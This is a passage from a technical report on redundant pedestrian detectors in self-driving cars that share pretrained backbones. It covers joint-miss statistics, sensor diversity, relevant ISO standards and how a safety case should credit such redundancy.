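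If two detectors are forced to always disagree about whether an unfamiliar scene contains a person, one of them always reports a person. A car that brakes when either detector reports a person will therefore never miss anyone in those scenes, but it will also brake in every unfamiliar scene where the road is empty.

Gottschalk and colleagues avoided this by penalising a network only for repeating the other's known mistakes. When A gives a wrong answer y, B's penalty is

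−log (1 − B's probability for y)

This penalty cut average accuracy on handwritten letters to 72%. Even if it had reduced the correlation between failures to zero, two such networks would both have been wrong on 7.8% of letters, whereas an ordinary pair was both wrong on only 6.5%. With 26 letters to choose from, B can also avoid the penalty by giving a different wrong answer, which doesn't prevent a joint failure.

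Other papers report problems with such losses too. *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* (2022) reports that an earlier loss of this kind lowered accuracy and could make training unstable. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) found that networks trained together on their combined loss can develop differences that don't carry over to new data. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) reports that the results of D-BAT and a similar method depend heavily on the architecture and the type of pretraining. A team would therefore have to test such a loss on its own backbone before relying on it.

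### Another sensor

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same real road scenes from the nuScenes dataset and recorded which detectors found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The miss rates, R and the correlation ρ in this table are calculated from their counts.

| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | R | ρ |
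|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| Pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 1.3 | 0.31 |
| Within 10 metres | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 1.8 | 0.16 |
| Beyond 50 metres | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 1.2 | 0.51 |

The correlation of 0.16 at close range is much lower than the 0.57 to 0.74 that Gottschalk and colleagues found between image classifiers without special training, although the tasks are very different. The correlation is higher far from the car, probably because distant objects are small in the image and return few lidar points. R is low there only because both detectors miss so many objects that it can't exceed 1.3.

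The lower correlation at close range is encouraging for emergency braking, but even there the two detectors missed the same object almost twice as often as independent detectors would. Both were probably trained on the same labelled scenes, which could explain some of the overlap. Cao and colleagues counted only misses, so their results don't show how many false alarms a second sensor would add.

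A second sensor also requires more hardware and computation, and some faults can affect both. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that redundancy may not be enough when faults are correlated or arise before the system combines the sensor data. For example, a software fault could freeze or delay the data from both sensors.

The sensors must also feed separate channels. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) tested detectors that combined camera and lidar data in one network. When the researchers removed all the lidar points, these detectors found no objects, even though the cameras still worked. A separate lidar channel would lose some of its value if its developers trained it to copy a camera model's features.

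### A check without a learned backbone

A lidar channel can detect obstacles without a neural network. Classical algorithms separate points on the ground from points above it and treat the latter as obstacles, so the system can stop for a wheelchair without recognising it as one.

*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) derived strict limits on what one such algorithm can detect. An engineer can use these limits to work out what kind of lidar a car needs to meet a given safety standard. *Perception Simplex* (2022) uses this kind of verifiable detection to back up a car's neural networks when they miss an obstacle.

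This check isn't built on a pretrained model, so it removes the shared backbone as a cause of joint failure. It needs little computation and no training images, but it can't tell a pedestrian from a harmless object of the same size, so it may cause unnecessary braking. Someone lying flat is hard to detect because few of the lidar points on their body are far above the road. If the check and a learned lidar channel use the same sensor, a broken lidar disables both.

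### What another training run can't fix

Cohen and colleagues distinguish mistakes that depend on the random seed from mistakes caused by a gap in the training sample. Another training run may correct the first kind but can't correct the second.

In the worst case, reducing the chance of such a joint failure to γ provably requires increasing the amount of data in proportion to log(1/γ). Suppose wheelchair users appear in 1 of every 10,000 road images. A random sample of 10,000 images has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Reducing that chance to 1 in 1,000 takes about 69,000 images.

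Dividing the data between two channels doesn't avoid this limit. If the group makes up a fraction q of the images, two separate sets of n images both lack it with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ × (1 − q)ⁿ = (1 − q)²ⁿ

The chance that both halves of a split training set lack a given kind of example is the same as the chance that the whole set lacks it. Splitting can help with other mistakes. In theory, two networks trained on separate halves can fail together less often than one network trained on all the data fails. But the proof assumes that the labels are perfect and that the networks can represent a perfect solution. In Gottschalk and colleagues' experiment, training the networks on separate images lowered the correlation between their failures but not the rate of joint failures.

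### When a weaker channel makes things worse

Adding a different but less accurate network can lower an ensemble's accuracy. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues averaged the predictions of MPL, a 90.2% accurate classifier, with those of the ResNet-50, accuracy fell to 89.0%. The ResNet-50 was right on some images that MPL got wrong, so both networks were wrong on only 7.9% of images, compared with 9.8% for MPL alone. But averaging introduced more mistakes than it corrected.

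If the car brakes when either channel reports a person, adding a weaker channel can't increase the number of missed pedestrians. But a team can still choose the wrong second channel. For rare misses, the joint miss rate is roughly

ρ √(p_A p_B)

where p_A and p_B are the channels' miss rates. If one candidate for channel B misses four times as many pedestrians as another, its correlation with A has to be less than half as high for it to be the better choice.

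Diversity also makes false alarms more frequent. If the channels raise false alarms at rates f_A and f_B, and at the same time at rate f_AB, the car brakes unnecessarily at a rate of

f_A + f_B − f_AB

When channels raise different false alarms, fewer of those alarms overlap, so the combined total is higher. A majority vote among three channels would suppress many of them, but it can also discard correct detections. Wen, Mendonça and colleagues ran three sizes of the YOLOv5 detector in a simulated car (*Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems*, 2024). The system accepted an object only if two detectors gave it the same label and their boxes overlapped by more than 80%.

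This system could tolerate random damage to one detector's weights. The experiment did not test for blind spots shared by all three detectors, which is the main risk when they come from one family. The voting rule would reject a pedestrian that only one detector found, or that two detectors found but outlined differently.

### Comparing the options

The measurements in this table come from different tasks, so they show roughly how well each option has worked but don't rank the options precisely.

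| Option | Best evidence on joint errors | Main cost | What the channels may still share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pretraining run | At least 10.9% → at least 9.1% (CIFAR-100) | About 800 GPU-hours for a ResNet-50 | Pretraining images |
| Different architecture | 19.4% → 17.1% (ImageNet) | A second backbone to develop and run | Pretraining images |
| Different data and objective | 19.4% → 15.5% with a trained head (ImageNet) | A second large model | Gaps common to web images |
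| Training from scratch | No clear reduction | Many labelled objects and longer training | Road images and labels |
| Pruning | 12% → 11% (sentences) | Repeated fine-tuning | Many pretrained weights |
| Penalty for shared mistakes | 6.5% → at least 7.8% (letters) | Large loss of accuracy | Backbone |
| Separate lidar network | 37.1% of pedestrians, against 29.4% if independent | Sensor and computing | Labels and timing faults |
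| Check without learning | Not measured | Sensor and false alarms | Lidar, if another channel uses it |

### A worked choice

Suppose a team has built channel A from its only large camera checkpoint and has 100,000 labelled road scenes with camera and lidar data. Its budget covers several ordinary training runs but not another large pretraining run. The car already has a lidar, its computer has room for a second network, and it brakes when either channel detects a person.

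All the following numbers are invented. Channel A misses 1,000 pedestrians per million scenes: 300 because of a flaw in the checkpoint's weights, 200 because of a gap in its pretraining images, and 500 among 10,000 hard scenes. On its own, it brakes unnecessarily 10 times per 100,000 kilometres. The team considers three candidates for channel B:

- **Another copy of the checkpoint.** It inherits the flaw and the gap and misses 5% of pedestrians in hard scenes.
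- **A small camera network pretrained on ImageNet.** It avoids the flaw but has the same gap, and it misses 25% of pedestrians in hard scenes.
- **A small lidar network trained from scratch.** It misses 2% of all pedestrians and 10% of those that channel A misses.

| Channel B | B misses per million | Both miss per million | Unnecessary braking per 100,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy | 1,000 | 525 | 14 |
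| Small camera network | 3,000 | 325 | 37 |
| Small lidar network | 20,000 | 100 | 50 |

The lidar network misses 20 times as many pedestrians as the copy, but a car with the lidar network misses less than a fifth as many as a car with the copy. Pruning the copy would not change this. If pruning reduced joint misses by a twelfth, as in the sentence experiment, 481 would remain.

The lidar network's disadvantage is unnecessary braking, which the team could reduce by making the car wait until the network has reported an obstacle in several frames in a row. If this delay cut the network's false alarms from 40 to 10 but raised the share of A's missed pedestrians that the network also misses from 10% to 15%, the car would miss 150 pedestrians per million scenes and brake unnecessarily 20 times per 100,000 kilometres. On these assumptions, the lidar network with the delay is the best choice.

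The decision depends mostly on how many of channel A's misses the lidar network also makes, so the team should measure this before investing further. It could collect scenes in which A missed a pedestrian and run a prototype of each candidate on them. If the lidar network with the delay missed more than 32.5% of those pedestrians, the small camera network would prevent more joint misses.

If the car had no lidar, the small camera network would be the best remaining candidate. The team could improve it cheaply if it knew what the pretraining gap was. If the gap was wheelchair users, for example, adding enough images of them to the network's training data could cut joint misses from 325 to about 125 per million.

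## What must a safety case show when channels share an upstream model?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the car with two pedestrian detectors, part of the argument would be that the car can tolerate a miss by one detector because the other will probably find the person. If the detectors share an upstream model, testing each one separately can't show that one will probably find a person the other has missed.

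Engineers look for such connections in a dependent failure analysis. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*, a guide to the standard's terms, the aim is to find any single event or cause that could defeat a required independence between two elements and violate a safety requirement. Failures are dependent when the probability that they occur together differs from the product of their separate probabilities, which means the joint-failure ratio R differs from 1.

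Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* lists two senses of "independence" in the standard, the absence of dependent failures that could violate a safety requirement and organisational separation between the parties who carry out a task. Different teams built the two pedestrian detectors, but that is evidence only of organisational independence.

A claim of independence can reduce the work required for each channel. exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms* links independence to decomposition, in which a maker splits a strict safety requirement between two elements and may then develop each to a less strict level. If both elements inherit a flaw from one checkpoint, the maker has relaxed the requirements on each without the protection that was supposed to justify it.

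### What the standards cover

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018) has a clause on dependent failures and an annex on how to identify them. But its scope excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system works when nothing has malfunctioned. A detector that misses a wheelchair user because it never learned to recognize wheelchairs is working as built, so the miss may fall outside the dependent-failure analysis.

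Werling and colleagues add that, under ISO 26262, developers are expected to fix every error they find. This isn't possible for perception, because no current system detects every pedestrian within 50 metres in all conditions. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such shortcomings. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) write in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* that neither standard explicitly mentions deep neural networks.

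*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both standards to AI. Because AI changes quickly, the document offers principles for building each project's assurance argument instead of detailed requirements. Its table of contents has no heading for pretrained models, so any guidance on them must be in broader clauses, such as those on architecture, data or tools.

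ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report for all industries, gives more specific advice on diversity. India has adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report's clause on redundancy describes training several models independently so that they are unlikely to be wrong on the same test cases. It lists eight ways to make redundant models differ, including using different teams, labelling rules, problem formulations, training data and sensing.

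The list does not include the models' starting weights, so the two pedestrian detectors would do well on it. An assessor would notice a problem only if they took "different training data" to include the pretraining images, or asked whether two copies of one backbone count as different technology.

Simulation can't show that redundant networks have no common-cause failures, although the same clause suggests using it for this. If two detectors never fail together in 10,000 simulated scenes, their true joint failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. A simulator that contains no wheelchairs also can't reveal a blind spot for them.

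TR 5469 gives an example of a monitor that could itself have this problem, although the report advises developers to consider how independent an AI monitor is from the main system. In the example, a smaller network learns from the main model's outputs and, with the help of labelled data, predicts how far to trust them.

Pavlitska and colleagues write that UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, requires rigorous justification of safety claims and identifies adversarial weaknesses as a challenge. Their short summary of the standard does not mention pretrained models.

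Several of these documents are due to change. ISO marked PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026. In October it registered a project for a full international standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, which will set general requirements and leave room for later parts on methods such as machine learning. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes a planned successor to TR 5469 that will contain requirements, including some for architectures. UL Solutions' *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the next edition of that standard would adapt its software part to machine learning, but not before 2027. The public summaries don't mention shared pretrained models, though the committees could still cover them.

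### Two networks on a golf cart

Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov give practical guidance on diversity in automated vehicles in *Mitigating potential deviations*, published by the University of York. One of their examples is a golf cart converted into an experimental taxi, which measures distance with both a stereo camera and lidar. They propose two implementations of a convolutional neural network for recognising objects, and say that using diverse components eliminates one type of common-cause failure.

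In their guidance, Bloomfield and colleagues warn developers against assuming independence and advise them to base estimates of failure correlation on experimental data where possible. They also suggest using different development tools, architectures and training sets, and keeping the testing team separate from the development team.

However, two networks could satisfy most of these suggestions and still have a common upstream model. Two teams using different development tools might start from the same weights, one with a TensorFlow checkpoint and the other with a copy converted to PyTorch. Even networks with different architectures might have learned from the same teacher model. The guidance does not address where the two networks' initial weights or training targets came from.

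The cart also shows how a joint miss could affect a channel with no shared backbone. It accepted the lidar's distance reading as long as the recognition networks detected a vehicle. Bloomfield and colleagues expect the distance function to return no value when no object is detected, so if both networks miss a vehicle, a correct lidar reading looks like an inconsistency. They don't specify how the cart handles this inconsistency, which could determine whether it stops.

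### An argument in six steps

For two channels with a common upstream model, a safety case could proceed as follows:

1. Declare each channel's lineage, including any teachers and labelling models.
2. State which failures the second channel has to cover.
3. Test both channels for weaknesses they may have inherited.
4. Compare the pair with a control pair that does not share the upstream model.
5. Decide how much credit the redundancy earns for each kind of failure.
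6. Repeat the affected steps when an upstream model changes.

A maker could include the declaration of lineage in the dependent failure analysis. Eclipse S-CORE's *DFA failure initiators*, a checklist from an open-source project for vehicle software, treats a shared library as a shared resource when a function and its safety mechanism use it. A shared checkpoint is similar, except that fine-tuning changes each copy. The checklist allows extra entries, so the maker could add checkpoints, teacher models and labelling models.

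An upstream model may be worth including in the safety case even if it causes few of each channel's misses. Werling and colleagues use "coupling factor" for a factor that influences several parts of a redundant system. They recommend including such factors in the risk calculation even when each effect is weak, because the effects together may change the overall risk.

The second step prevents the maker from claiming more than the design can deliver. A second computer covers a crash of the first, and a second camera covers a dirty lens, whatever the networks have in common. If channel B has to cover only those failures, the shared checkpoint hardly matters, but the maker then can't also count on B to find people that A fails to recognise.

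### Testing for inherited weaknesses

A team can test a suspected weakness, such as an inherited response to chain-like patterns, by collecting scenes with and without those patterns and counting the pedestrians that both channels miss in each set.

Some weaknesses appear only when two conditions coincide. In an invented example from Werling and colleagues, engineers test whether four factors affect the distance at which a sensor detects another vehicle. They first change one factor at a time, over 100 trials, and find no clear effect of the vehicle's orientation. They then test all 16 combinations of high and low values, over 96 trials, and find that orientation does matter. The example's formula gives orientation an effect only when the car is travelling fast, and the first trials varied orientation only at low speed. Similarly, two detectors might both have trouble with mesh fences, but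 only at dusk.

Targeted tests can also put an upper bound on the rate of rare joint misses with far fewer scenes than random tests. Suppose a pedestrian is behind a mesh fence in 1 of every 1,000 encounters. If a team tests 3,000 such encounters without a joint miss, the joint miss rate behind fences is below 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Fences then cause at most about one joint miss per million encounters. A random sample would need about 3 million encounters to include as many with fences.

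TR 5469 likewise recommends making rare but high-impact events more frequent in the evaluation data. The limit is only as accurate as the estimate of how often fences occur, and it doesn't cover weaknesses the team hasn't thought of.

### The control pair

A control pair matches the real pair as closely as possible, except that its two detectors start from separate checkpoints. The team needs to build only one extra detector, B′, by retraining channel B from another checkpoint. It can then compare the pair A and B with the pair A and B′.

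Suppose the team runs all three detectors on 10,000 images, each with one pedestrian, and each detector misses 100 people:

| Pair | Each detector misses | Both miss | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction if failures are independent | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B, shared checkpoint | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| A and B′, separate checkpoints | 100 | 12 | 12 |

Of the 100 people that A misses, B finds 70 and B′ finds 88. Sharing a checkpoint therefore adds an estimated 18 joint misses, more than half of the 30 for A and B.

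The control pair's failures are not independent either. If they were, 12 or more joint misses would occur in fewer than one in a billion such tests. Hard scenes and similar training images or labels probably explain much of the excess. If both checkpoints were pretrained on the same images, the difference of 18 reflects only the shared weights. Otherwise, it also includes the effect of sharing pretraining images.

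The size of the difference is uncertain because the counts are small. Let b be the number of people whom A and B both miss but B′ finds, and c the number whom A and B′ both miss but B finds. People missed by all three detectors count equally for both pairs and cancel out, so

difference = b − c, with a standard error of about √(b + c)

If all three detectors miss the same 8 people, b is 22 and c is 4. The difference is 18 with a standard error of 5.1, so the 95% range is about 8 to 28. If no person is missed by all three, b is 30 and c is 12, and the range widens to about 5 to 31. The test gives good evidence that the shared checkpoint makes this pair worse, but only a rough estimate of how much worse.

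These ranges assume that every image is a separate observation. Thirty video frames of three pedestrians are closer to three observations than to thirty, so the team should count encounters instead of frames.

The ranges also leave out variation between training runs. If fine-tuning B again with a new random seed typically changed its joint misses with A by about 10, a difference of 18 between one B and one B′ would be weak evidence that the checkpoints caused it. The team would have to train several copies of each.

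### How much credit?

A strict rule would give channels with a shared backbone no credit for independence. An assessor could apply it from the lineage records, without a joint test. It would also account for dangers that ordinary road tests can't reveal, such as a backdoor in the checkpoint. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, reported that the effect of redundant AI models on safety was still unclear, which is another reason for caution.

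But the strict rule could be too lenient on other pairs. If separate checkpoints earned full credit, the maker could multiply the miss rates of A and B′ and claim 1 joint miss per 10,000 images, even though the test found 12. The rule could also favour the wrong design. If the only available detector with a separate backbone missed 40 of the people that A misses, the rule would rank it above B, which misses 30.

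The alternative is to choose the pair by measured performance. A pedestrian is safer with whichever pair misses fewer people, regardless of where the weights came from. But a measurement covers only the tested conditions, and good detectors fail together so rarely that a small test gives little evidence of how often they do. If each detector missed 1 person in 1,000, a test of 10,000 encounters with no joint miss would support a claimed joint miss rate only about three times lower than that of one detector alone.

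The two views are easier to reconcile if the safety case distinguishes multiplying the channels' miss rates from claiming the joint miss rate that a test supports. Multiplying is not justified for either pair in the example. For A and B, 30 joint misses support a claim of at most about 41 per 10,000, at 95% confidence. This is 2.4 times better than one detector, whereas multiplying the rates would have implied a hundredfold improvement. For A and B′, the limit is about 19 per 10,000, or five times better than one detector.

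The credit should also depend on the kind of failure:

| Failure | Reasonable credit for A and B |
|---|---|
| One computer crashes | Full, if the computers and their power supplies are separate |
| Ordinary misses in tested conditions | The joint miss rate that the test supports |
| A suspected inherited weakness | The joint miss rate that a targeted test supports |
| Misses in untested conditions | None |
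| An attack prepared on the shared checkpoint | None, unless attacks on both finished channels show otherwise |
| A backdoor in the shared checkpoint | None |

"None" means that the safety case treats the pair as a single detector for that failure. B may well detect some people that A misses in untested conditions, but the maker has no evidence of how many. If the resulting credit is too low for the car's safety target, the maker has to change the design, for example by adding a lidar channel, or restrict where the car can drive itself.

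The control pair is mainly useful for estimating what the maker would gain by replacing B's backbone. If B′ had also missed about 30 of the 100 that A missed, another checkpoint of that kind would probably not be worth the expense. The control pair does not change the credit for A and B in tested conditions, because the joint miss rate of A and B does not depend on B′.

### Suppliers who will not disclose lineage

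A supplier may treat its upstream models as a trade secret, or may not know all of them. The joint test still works, because it needs only the outputs of both channels for the same scenes. A control pair is harder to arrange, since usually only the supplier can retrain its detector from a different checkpoint.

A safety case can claim credit for the measured performance of a channel whose lineage is undisclosed. For backdoors, attacks and untested conditions, the cautious assumption is that the channel shares a checkpoint with the other channel. Suppliers therefore have a reason to disclose lineage, because a channel with a documented separate lineage could earn credit against a backdoor in the other channel's checkpoint.

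Suppliers who want to keep their models secret could show their records to an independent assessor, who would tell the car maker only whether the channels share an upstream model. The assessor would need each model's full ancestry, not just file hashes, because converting a checkpoint to another format changes its hash. Provenance tests could check some of the records.

The contract should also require the supplier to report when an upstream model changes, even if the supplier doesn't name the model. Otherwise the car maker may not know that its joint test is out of date.

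### After an upstream update

An upstream vendor's tests of a backbone, however thorough, don't carry over to the finished channels. Ullrich and colleagues point out that fine-tuning changes the weights and so makes earlier validation of the backbone obsolete. Each new version of a backbone therefore requires new tests of every channel that adopts it.

Bloomfield and colleagues warn that retraining can improve a network's average performance and still introduce new faults. With redundant channels, an update can improve one channel without harming the other and still make the pair worse. Suppose a car brakes when either channel detects a person, so it misses someone only when both channels do. Channels A and B start from unrelated checkpoints, each misses 100 people in 10,000 images, and both miss the same 12. B's supplier then switches to the checkpoint that A uses. B's misses fall to 80,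 but joint misses rise to 25, so the car now misses about twice as many people, and tests of B alone show only the improvement.

Replacing a teacher or labelling model can have a similar effect, so the lineage record should cover changes to the training process as well as to the software in the car.

The maker can reduce the cost of repeated testing by keeping the raw sensor data. Werling and colleagues record their test-track experiments so that they can run each new software version on the same data. A maker could do this with both channels and list the people the old pair detected but the new pair misses. It should also add new scenes each time, because developers may have tuned the channels to the old ones.

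ISO's specification for AI in road vehicles has clauses on periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument and on revalidation and re-approval after retraining. A newly discovered flaw in an upstream model is also a good reason to re-evaluate the argument, even if nothing in the car has changed. If researchers find a backdoor in a public checkpoint, a maker with complete lineage records can quickly check which channels descend from it.
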